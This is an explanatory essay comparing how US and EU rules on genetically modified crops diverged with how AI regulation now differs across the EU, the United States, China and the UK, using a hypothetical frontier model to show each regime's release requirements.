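# Would AI regulation split across jurisdictions the way genetically modified crop rules did?

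## What happened to the rules on genetically modified crops?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have altered by genetic engineering, usually by inserting a gene from another organism. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. The United States and the European Union had much the same scientific evidence but wrote very different rules. Those differences led to a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and put the two on opposite sides when international bodies tried to set common standards. Most of the difference remains thirty years later.

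The two sides are now writing rules for artificial intelligence, and the crop dispute is an obvious precedent for anyone who expects those rules to diverge. How good a precedent it is depends on why their crop rules diverged.

### What the crops were for

People changed the genes of their crops long before they knew genes existed, by saving seed from the best plants and crossing one variety with another. From the 1940s, breeders also used radiation or chemicals to produce new mutations in plants. Kenneally and O'Farrell's *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation* reports more than 3,400 crop varieties produced this way. Genetic engineering is more selective, because a scientist chooses which gene to insert. That gene can come from a species the plant could never breed with. The first such transfer, in 1973, was from one bacterium to another.

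Two traits account for most of the genetically modified crops that farmers grow. One is herbicide tolerance, and the soybean is the standard example. Glyphosate, the weedkiller that the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup, kills almost any green plant by blocking an enzyme the plant needs. Monsanto's scientists found a bacterium with a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, and put the gene for that version into the soybean. A farmer who plants these "Roundup Ready" beans can spray the whole field while the crop is growing and kill the weeds without killing the beans.

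The other trait is insect resistance, and maize is the main example. *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, is a soil bacterium that makes proteins poisonous to certain insects. A maize plant with a Bt gene makes the protein itself. The early varieties targeted one pest, the European corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk, where it is hard to reach with sprays.

Genetically modified crops appealed to farmers mostly because of cost. Herbicide-tolerant crops made weed control cheaper and simpler, and Bt maize was insurance against borers, worth more where they were common. The US Department of Agriculture's data series *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* shows that herbicide-tolerant soybeans went from 17% of American soybean acres in 1997 to 68% in 2001, and Bt maize from about 8% of maize acres in 1997 to 19% in 2000. Monsanto had an interest in selling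 the seed because it also sold the weedkiller, and a farmer who bought Roundup Ready soybeans was likely to buy Roundup too.

### From Asilomar to the first cargoes

Scientists worried about genetic engineering before anyone had a product to sell. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 researchers meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter laboratory containment for the riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules along those lines for the research it funded.

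Crops posed a different problem because they grow in open fields, where they can't be contained. In June 1986, the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, based on the premise that existing laws were enough. Three agencies shared the work: the Food and Drug Administration for food, the Department of Agriculture for plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency for plants that make their own pesticide. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, instead passed a new law, Directive 90/220, in April 1990. It covered GM organisms as a class, on the view that the method of making a plant was itself a reason to examine it. Anyone releasing a GM organism, in a trial plot or on the market, needed prior approval.

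The European procedure gave every member state a say. A company applied in one country, and if that country's authority was in favour, the other governments received the application. If none of them objected, the first country gave its consent. A single objection sent the decision to European level, where member states voted on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The directive also contained a safeguard clause, which let a government provisionally ban an approved product at home if it had "justifiable reasons" to consider the product a risk to health or the environment.

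For a few years these two systems produced similar results. The EU approved a herbicide-tolerant tobacco in June 1994. American regulators cleared the Roundup Ready soybean in May 1995, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005). The EU approved the same soybean on 3 April 1996 for import and processing, but not for planting, according to the European Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004).

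American farmers harvested their first commercial GM soybeans that autumn. The beans made up only about 2% of the harvest, but grain handlers, who pool crops from many farms, mixed them with the rest. When the first cargoes reached European ports late in the year, buyers had no practical way to choose beans free of GM material. Maize from the same harvest was also a problem, because the EU did not formally approve its first GM maize, a Bt variety called Bt-176 from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, until 23 January 1997. The shipments drew wide public attention to GM food in Europe. At the World Food Summit in Rome that November, protesters calling for a ban pelted the US agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, with grain.

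### National bans and the moratorium

Austria banned Bt-176 on 14 February 1997, three weeks after the EU approved it, and Luxembourg did the same in March. Both governments relied on the safeguard clause in the 1990 directive. By July 2001 member states had invoked it nine times: Austria three times, France twice, and Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom once each. The EU's scientific committees reviewed the evidence behind each ban and, according to the European Commission, found nothing new that would justify overturning the original approval. The bans stayed in place. The Commission could have taken the governments to court but, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, chose not to at the time.

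Until then the dispute had been about products that were already approved, but new approvals soon stopped too. The Commission approved three GM maizes and an oilseed rape on 22 April 1998, and no other GM crop was approved for six years.

The refusal became explicit when the EU's environment ministers met in June 1999. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have any new authorisations suspended until the EU had adopted rules on labelling and tracing. Seven other governments (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) signed a milder text. *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary record on eu.dk, contains both declarations. The seven promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and undertook to authorise nothing until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the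 environment. Read literally, that standard is very hard to meet, so even the milder text was strict. Of the fifteen member states, only Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom signed neither.

The five, with Belgium and Austria joining them later, had enough votes to block any new approval, according to a Reuters chronology that a campaign site reproduced in GM Watch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). That was all a moratorium needed. Nobody ever enacted it, and this is why accounts disagree about when it began:

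- **April 1998** marks the last approval of GM crops.
- **October 1998** marks the last approval of any GM plant, two lines of carnation. The United States and Canada used this month in their WTO complaint.
- **June 1999** marks the ministers' declarations. The WTO panel that heard the complaint chose this date, and found a general de facto moratorium running from then until August 2003.

The end date of August 2003 is a little artificial. It is the month the WTO set up the panel, and the first new approval came nine months later. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's summary of the case, records that the EU argued to the panel that no moratorium had existed.

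The Commission wanted approvals to restart. In July 2001 it proposed rules on labelling and tracing and assured the United States that the moratorium would end within weeks. That October, ministers from eight countries refused to restart approvals until the new rules were in force. Four of the eight countries (Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden) had signed the milder text in 1999, so resistance had, if anything, hardened.

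### The laws of 2001 to 2003

New approvals required new laws. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002 and tightened the step-by-step assessment of GM organisms that companies wanted to release. Twelve of the fifteen governments missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Two regulations on GM food and feed followed in 2003 and took effect in April 2004.

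The biggest practical change was in labelling. Previously, many foods needed no GM label if a laboratory could find no modified DNA or protein in them, which exempted highly refined products such as soybean oil. The new rules base labelling on origin, so oil from GM soybeans and glucose syrup from GM maize need a label even where no test could distinguish them from the ordinary kind. Every business between the farm and the shop must also record who supplied a GM product and who received it, and keep the records for five years.

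Grain picks up stray GM kernels in lorries, silos and ships, so the law had to allow some unlabelled traces. The Commission had set the limit at 1% for maize and soy in January 2000, and a committee of the European Parliament voted for 0.5% in 2002. The final limit was 0.9%, and it applies only to traces that are accidental and unavoidable. The limit turned out to matter less than the exemption for meat, milk and eggs, which need no label even if the animals ate GM feed. The feed itself must be labelled.

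The 2003 rules also changed how crops are approved. A company can file a single application for growing, importing and processing a crop. The European Food Safety Authority, which was new at the time, assesses the risks. The Commission then drafts a decision, and a committee of national officials votes on it. If the committee cannot reach a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes, the draft goes to ministers in the Council. If the ministers cannot reach one either, the Commission adopts the decision.

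Bt11 sweetcorn, from the Swiss company Syngenta, shows how much approvals depended on that last step, although it went through under an older food law with a similar sequence. Dutch authorities gave their initial assessment in April 2000, and the EU's scientific committee gave its opinion in March 2002. National officials failed to reach a majority in December 2003. Ministers then had three months to act, but they reached no majority for or against. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved imports of the canned corn, the first GM authorisation since 1998. The Commission also approved the next two products, both Monsanto maize, after ministers had failed to decide. Approvals had therefore resumed without the member states' agreement, and they came slowly. By June 2007 the EU had approved nine GM products since 1998 and more than 35 were waiting, according to Cohen's (2007) *Annual Agricultural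 Biotechnology Report* for the US Department of Agriculture.

### The size of the gap

The United States and the EU differ more than their approval counts suggest. Kenneally and O'Farrell cite 2015 figures of more than 100 approved GM crops with a single engineered trait in the United States and fewer than 40 in the EU. But nearly all the EU approvals allow only import and use. EU farmers can plant only one GM crop, a Bt maize called MON 810, which was part of the April 1998 batch.

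American farmers planted 75.4 million hectares of GM crops in 2024, according to Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025). ISAAA (2026), which promotes crop biotechnology, puts the figure at 79.9 million. The American area barely changed in 2025, while the world total reached a record 216 million hectares, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. By 2025, GM varieties covered 96% of American soybean acres, and Bt varieties covered 87% of maize acres.

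Spain, the largest grower in the EU, expected to plant almost 70,000 hectares of Bt maize in 2025. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, puts Spain's share of the EU's GM area at about 95%, with Portugal growing the rest. The EU total is therefore a little over 70,000 hectares, roughly a thousandth of the GM area in the United States. It has shrunk from 112,000 hectares in a 2020 count that ISAAA summarised. Spanish farmers seem to choose GM seed for much the same reasons as American ones. They plant MON 810, a Bt maize, mainly in the Ebro valley, where the corn borer is endemic, and have little reason to pay for it elsewhere.

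Europeans consume large quantities of GM crops indirectly, through animals fed on them. The EU grows too little protein feed for its livestock and has to import it. Henard, Rehder and Williams (2012), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, put its dependence at 32 million tonnes of soy products a year, nearly all from GM varieties grown in Argentina, Brazil and the United States. The 2020 count was more than 30 million tonnes of soy products, plus 10 to 20 million tonnes of maize products. The EU still routinely approves GM crops for this trade. The European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025) announced the approval of one new GM maize and three renewals, all for food and feed.

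The labelling rules help to explain this odd arrangement. Pig farmers see the GM label on soy meal and generally do not mind, but shoppers see no label on the pork. Most food makers have changed their recipes to avoid a label that shoppers would see on foods such as oil and biscuits. Guerrero found very few GM-labelled products on sale even in Spain, the most accepting of the large growers and importers. Europe's rules therefore keep GM crops out of its fields and mostly off its ingredient lists, while allowing large imports for animal feed.

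### Three tests of a split

A split is a lasting difference in rules that makes the same product lawful or saleable in one jurisdiction and not in another. Most differences between countries' rules are little more than a nuisance for exporters. Three tests help distinguish splits from these lesser differences, and they work for AI models as well as for maize.

Whether a GM crop is lawful in a given place can depend on how it is used. Farmers in Iowa may plant Roundup Ready soybeans, while farmers in France may not plant them but may feed imported ones to pigs. A test of whether rules have split therefore has to cover uses as well as products. If an AI company could sell the same model on both sides of the Atlantic, but the law on one side banned a particular use of it, that would be a real but partial split.

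**Do companies keep separate products or supply chains?** American exporters' responses to the EU's rules differed by product. Exporters of bulk maize mostly gave up the EU market. They had sold about 1.75 million tons a year to Spain and Portugal before 1997, but ordinary shipments now contained varieties the EU had not approved. In the 1998–99 season, Spanish purchases fell by more than 90% and Portuguese purchases stopped. Exporters of food ingredients for the non-GM market paid to keep GM grain out at every step from the field onwards. Soybean producers kept a single supply chain and let the EU's approvals determine when new varieties reached both markets. The EU took 11.7% of American soybean exports in 2004, and the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found producers reluctant to introduce any new GM variety before the EU had approved it. If AI companies do the same, they could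 sell the same product everywhere even if jurisdictions' rules differ widely.

**Does the difference survive years of pressure to remove it?** The European rules had powerful opponents from the start, including some in Brussels. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the WTO in 2003. In April 2005 the Commission told five governments to lift their bans on approved crops, but that June ministers voted to let the bans stand, the first time they had reached a qualified majority for or against any GM proposal. A reform in 2026 relaxed the EU's rules for some plants from newer gene-editing techniques, but that was 27 years after the ministers' 1999 declarations, and MON 810 is still the only GM crop grown commercially in the EU. Differences in AI rules that are only a year or two old are too recent to judge by this test.

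## How far apart are the rules on AI now?

On paper, the rules are very far apart. The European Union has an AI statute that covers products from chatbots to lifts, while the United States has no general AI statute. The rules differ much less for developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable models at the time of their release. Even without a general statute, the US government forced two such models off the market in June 2026.

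### The EU: one statute on a moving timetable

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a short list of practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions. A longer list of uses counts as "high-risk", including hiring, credit scoring and border control, as does AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the maker must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law's requirements. Makers can carry out this check themselves for most of the listed uses. Chatbots and AI-generated images are subject to lighter transparency duties, and most other software has no specific duties.

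Large language models are hard to classify by use, because the same model can screen job applicants and write poems. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for "general-purpose AI models". Every company that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most advanced models, identified mainly by the amount of computation used in training, must also notify the Commission, test the models, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as help with building biological weapons. They must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

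These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office, the unit in charge, spent that year in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, most of whom had signed a voluntary code of practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company for refusing an information request. These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters.

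The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on the same day as the enforcement powers, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. Accounts variously date its adoption to May, June or July. Negotiators reached their compromise in May, according to A&O Shearman (2026), another law firm. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records the European Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, so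 June is the best date for its adoption. The regulation itself is dated 8 July.

AI systems for listed uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those that are safety parts of products have until 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the deadlines moved because of delays in setting up national authorities and in producing the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The preamble also describes a grace period for companies that have put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline. They may keep selling that type of system without meeting the new duties until they significantly change its design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could qualify, though it might soon lose the exemption if its maker keeps redesigning it.

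The amendment gave frontier developers no comparable relief and left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. It also put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI products whose underlying model comes from the same company or corporate group. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The ban can apply to a general-purpose image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

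### The United States: a voluntary scheme and two withdrawn models

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Without a statute, federal policy towards frontier developers rests largely on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

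*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US order published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary scheme. Federal agencies develop a classified test of models' cybersecurity capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It is narrower than the EU's rules in one respect, since a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

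Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power: it applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the newest models from the American developer Anthropic. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

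Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), though American citizens could lawfully have kept their access. The Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

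While the controls were still in force, a second developer, OpenAI, limited its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch of the model, GPT-5.6. The restricted release began on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad one on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same view in June.

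An analysis on Just Security, a law and policy site, objects that mandatory preclearance would need a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it. That may well be right about the order, but the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead, and OpenAI agreed to a request, so a court had little to strike down.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to these models in June and July, but it is harder to tell how well it describes later releases. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. A normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The law firm Spencer Fane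 notes that the government instead imposed and lifted these controls through private letters to one company, so other developers learned little about what it would require of them.

In September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In October, a new federal task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company that misses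 a deadline breaks no law.

### California and New York

In the US, the binding safety duties most like the EU's come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, the companies must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played.

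The company must give some information to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. It must regularly send a summary of the risks from using its models internally, and it must report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors originally wanted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California in requiring disclosure and reporting. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

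Neither California's law nor New York's requires approval before release, and the penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. By comparison, a company with €50 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of €1.5 billion. But a state law that requires companies to publish their safety plans lets outsiders check them, though how well this works depends on implementation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices at this stage will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

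### Three bills before Congress

Congress may yet go further than either state. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national rules, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two bills.

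Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. Independent organisations would test the models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. SAFE is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

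None of the three is close to becoming law. But if Congress passed MONITOR or SAFE, the written American rules for releasing a frontier model would be stricter than the European ones, since the AI Act does not require developers to get approval for general-purpose models.

### China and the United Kingdom

China has no comprehensive AI statute either, but it controls which AI services reach the public more tightly than the EU or the United States does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, many of which are political,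 and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Under China's measures, registration is formally a filing, but a company cannot open its service to the public until the regulator accepts it. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank that opposes similar vetting by the US government, calls this veto power over which AI products Chinese citizens can use. The institute is a partisan source, but its description fits how registration works. Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files.

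These rules mainly govern content, and they exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China. They contain little like the Western duties to assess catastrophic risk. That could change, since on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

The United Kingdom has relied mainly on its existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

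### One model, released in four places

Suppose a large American company has trained a model called Heron, which exceeds every threshold in these laws and is unusually good at finding software flaws. The company wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot in December 2026.

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron will cross the computation threshold, which may be before training has finished. Once it has assessed the risks, prepared its documentation and published a summary of the training data, it can release Heron without official approval. If the AI Office later finds a serious risk, it can ask for further safeguards and ultimately have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

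In the United States, California requires the company to have its safety framework online and to publish its report on Heron by release day. New York's law has not taken effect yet. Federal law requires nothing before release, but Heron's hacking ability makes it an obvious candidate for the NSA's list. After what happened in June, the company would probably offer the government early access and wait if officials asked it to, because the Commerce Department could otherwise apply export controls with immediate effect.

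Heron would probably not launch in China, since American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. A Chinese company with an equivalent model would run the security assessment, file with the regulator's local office and wait for registration. In Britain, Heron's developer could give the AI Security Institute early access, but no AI-specific law would require it to.

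| Place | Before or at release | After release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment; documentation; public summary of training data | Serious incident reports; answers to information requests | The Commission, after release |
| US (federal) | Nothing mandatory; voluntary early access for the government | Voluntary audits and incident reports under the accord and task force | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
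| California | Public safety framework and report on the model | Incident reports; regular summaries of risk from internal use | No state agency has a specific power to block release |
| China | Security assessment and registration | Content labels; continued compliance with content rules | The Cyberspace Administration, before or after release |
| UK | Voluntary testing | No AI-specific filing | No AI regulator has a general power to block release |

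The EU regulates AI very differently from GM crops. Heron needs no prior consent, and no member state can force a European vote on it by objecting. China is the strictest of the four jurisdictions about making developers wait for an official's permission, and the United States has recently come closer to requiring it than the EU has.

The EU and US differ little on frontier safety. California, New York and the EU all expect a frontier developer to plan for catastrophic risks, assess its models against that plan and report serious incidents. The deadlines, forms and penalties differ, and the EU can also examine a model directly, which the two state laws do not provide for. Still, a company could do one set of tests and write them up for several authorities. The American side, however, depends on two states and on federal officials whose requests could change from one month to the next.

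### Where the gap is wide

The gap widens once somebody uses Heron. Suppose another company builds a tool with it that ranks job applicants. The EU classes that tool as high-risk. From December 2027, its maker will have to manage its risks, check the quality of the data, keep records and register the tool in an EU database. Employers will also have to assign trained people to oversee it.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Ordinary discrimination law applies to an employer who uses the tool, and a few states and cities add requirements. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. Illinois has required employers to tell applicants if they use AI in hiring since January 2026. An employer elsewhere may have no AI-specific duties.

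Even so, these differences only make the tool more expensive to sell in Europe. Its maker might add a feature that uses applicants' faces in video interviews to infer how enthusiastic they feel. The EU has banned emotion inference in the workplace since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. No American federal law bans it. The split is only partial, because Heron itself remains available in both the EU and the United States.

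The wider gap over hiring may also change. The EU has already postponed its high-risk duties for listed uses by 16 months, and they do not yet apply to anyone. If they take effect as planned, European and American employers will be using the same model under very different rules.

### "Europe regulates, America innovates"

The popular summary that Europe regulates while America innovates is partly right. Europe has written detailed rules for uses such as hiring, and the United States mostly has not. American companies build most of the leading models, but that alone does not show that light rules are the reason, and those same companies sell their models in Europe under the AI Act.

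The US and the EU both regulate frontier models. The Trump administration came to office promising to keep government out of the industry's way, but by June 2026, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* was describing a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A developer might reasonably prefer the EU's duties, which it can read in advance, to a request from Washington that it cannot predict. Defenders of the American approach could answer that officials responding to a dangerous new capability need to move faster than a statute allows.

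The June order also reversed the roles in the crop dispute. European governments had kept American seed out of their fields, whereas the American government barred Europeans from using Fable 5, an American product that its own citizens could still lawfully use. If Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans alone, the result would have looked like a split. But the order lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to count as one.

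## Does it matter whether the law looks at how a thing is made or at what it is?

The usual explanation for the split over genetically modified crops is that American law regulates the product and European law regulates the process. A product-based rule depends on what a thing is or does, while a process-based rule depends on how it was made. For example, requiring a safety review for any food with a new allergen is product-based, and requiring one for any food from a genetically engineered plant is process-based.

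This describes the reasoning on each side fairly well. It is much less convincing as an account of why the rules split.

### The American case for judging the product

In the spring of 1984 the White House set up a working group to decide whether laws written for ordinary foods, drugs and pesticides would also work for genetically engineered ones. The group concluded that they mostly would, with some extra requirements for certain microbes. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) gives the reasons. Existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and companies already understood them. A single biotechnology law would have been awkward to write because it would have covered foods, medicines and pesticides that different agencies already regulated. The officials also said they wanted to avoid holding back an infant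 industry.

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, made the scientific argument in 1987, writing that a safety assessment should depend on the organism and its environment, "not on the method by which it was modified". The National Research Council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989) adopted the same principle. Its committee expected engineered crops to pose the same risks as conventionally bred crops with similar traits. It also saw an advantage in the newer methods, because scientists would know more exactly what they had changed.

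The committee accepted that some engineered plants might be unsafe. It wanted regulators to ask first whether they were familiar with the plant, the trait and the place where it would grow. If they were not, they should ask whether they could confine the plant and what would happen if it escaped. The report became a foundation of American policy on GM crops in general, although the committee had considered only small field trials in the contiguous United States and left out human health and large-scale commercial planting.

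The FDA's *Statement of Policy* (1992) applied the principle to food. A food's legal status would depend on its characteristics and intended use, "irrespective of the method" of developing it. The agency pointed out that people had genetically modified nearly every crop they eat, and that ordinary plants can be dangerous too. Cassava, for example, can release cyanide if prepared badly. Almost any breeding technique can cause unexpected changes, and breeders were used to finding and discarding the bad plants.

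Under this policy a company needed the FDA's approval if it had added a substance different enough from what people already ate to raise a safety question, but not merely because it had used genetic engineering. Otherwise the company was responsible for making sure its food was safe, and the FDA could act against the product later if it wasn't. Companies could consult the agency before selling a product, and Calgene, which made the Flavr Savr tomato, was the first to do so about a genetically engineered plant.

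Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* links this policy to a doctrine called "substantial equivalence". Scientists compare the new food with its ordinary counterpart on measures such as nutrients and natural toxins. If the two match apart from the new trait, safety testing can concentrate on that trait. Critics objected that nobody had defined how close the match had to be. In *Nature* in 1999, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer called the concept a commercial and political judgement presented as a scientific one.

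From 1997, the EU also let companies put some GM foods on the market with a simple notification if the foods were substantially equivalent to existing ones. It closed this route for GM foods in its 2003 regulation. According to the regulation's preamble, substantial equivalence is a key step in assessing safety but not a safety assessment in itself.

### The European case for judging the process

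European legislators were more concerned about what might happen if a release went wrong. The preamble to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) starts from the principle that environmental law should prevent harm. It adds that living organisms reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. It therefore calls for examining each organism before release and moving in stages from the laboratory to small trials and then larger ones, with each stage depending on the results of the last.

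The directive also had a commercial purpose. Member states were writing their own rules on GM organisms, and differences between those rules would have obstructed trade inside the common market. With a single law, a company could in principle get one approval and sell throughout that market.

Under the directive, an organism counts as genetically modified if its genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Read literally, that definition includes plants bred with radiation or chemicals, a technique called mutagenesis. The directive exempts them because lawmakers wanted to leave out techniques with "a long safety record".

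So both sides were willing to relax the rules where they had experience. The American committee asked about experience with the plant and its trait, while the European legislators asked about experience with the technique. Their answers differ most when a breeder uses an unfamiliar technique to produce a familiar trait.

### Three ways to make the same crop

Oilseed rape, whose food-grade varieties are known as canola, is a good test because companies have made it tolerant to herbicides in all of these ways:

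- **Inserting a gene.** The company AgrEvo added two bacterial genes to make a line called HCN92, which survives the weedkiller glufosinate, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Decision Document DD95-01*.
- **Mutation breeding.** Pioneer Hi-Bred treated immature pollen cells with a chemical that causes random mutations. It grew the cells in a dish containing an imidazolinone, a different type of weedkiller, and bred from the survivors. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Decision Document DD95-03* describes the result.
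- **Gene editing.** BASF changed two chosen points in one of the plant's own genes to make a line called CLB-1, which also survives imidazolinones. Health Canada's *Novel food information* describes the technique, which uses short pieces of DNA to direct the mutation.

The plants from Pioneer and BASF both have small changes to the same enzyme, which stop the weedkiller from disabling it. Neither contains a gene from another species.

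Canada reviewed all three in the same way. A "novel trait" triggers review, and tolerance to a new herbicide counts as one however the breeder achieved it. For Pioneer's plants in 1995, regulators considered whether they could become weeds, pass the trait to wild relatives, become pests, harm other organisms or affect biodiversity. Pioneer supplied data from 21 locations. When the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2014) approved BASF's plant, it used the same five criteria and also considered whether the altered enzyme might be toxic or cause allergies.

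American law treated HCN92 differently from the others. Under regulations called Part 340, which it has since tried to overhaul, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated engineered organisms containing DNA from a plant pest. Most developers in the 1990s used such DNA, and they often carried new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours. A gene-edited plant without pest DNA generally fell outside these rules, as did mutation-bred plants.

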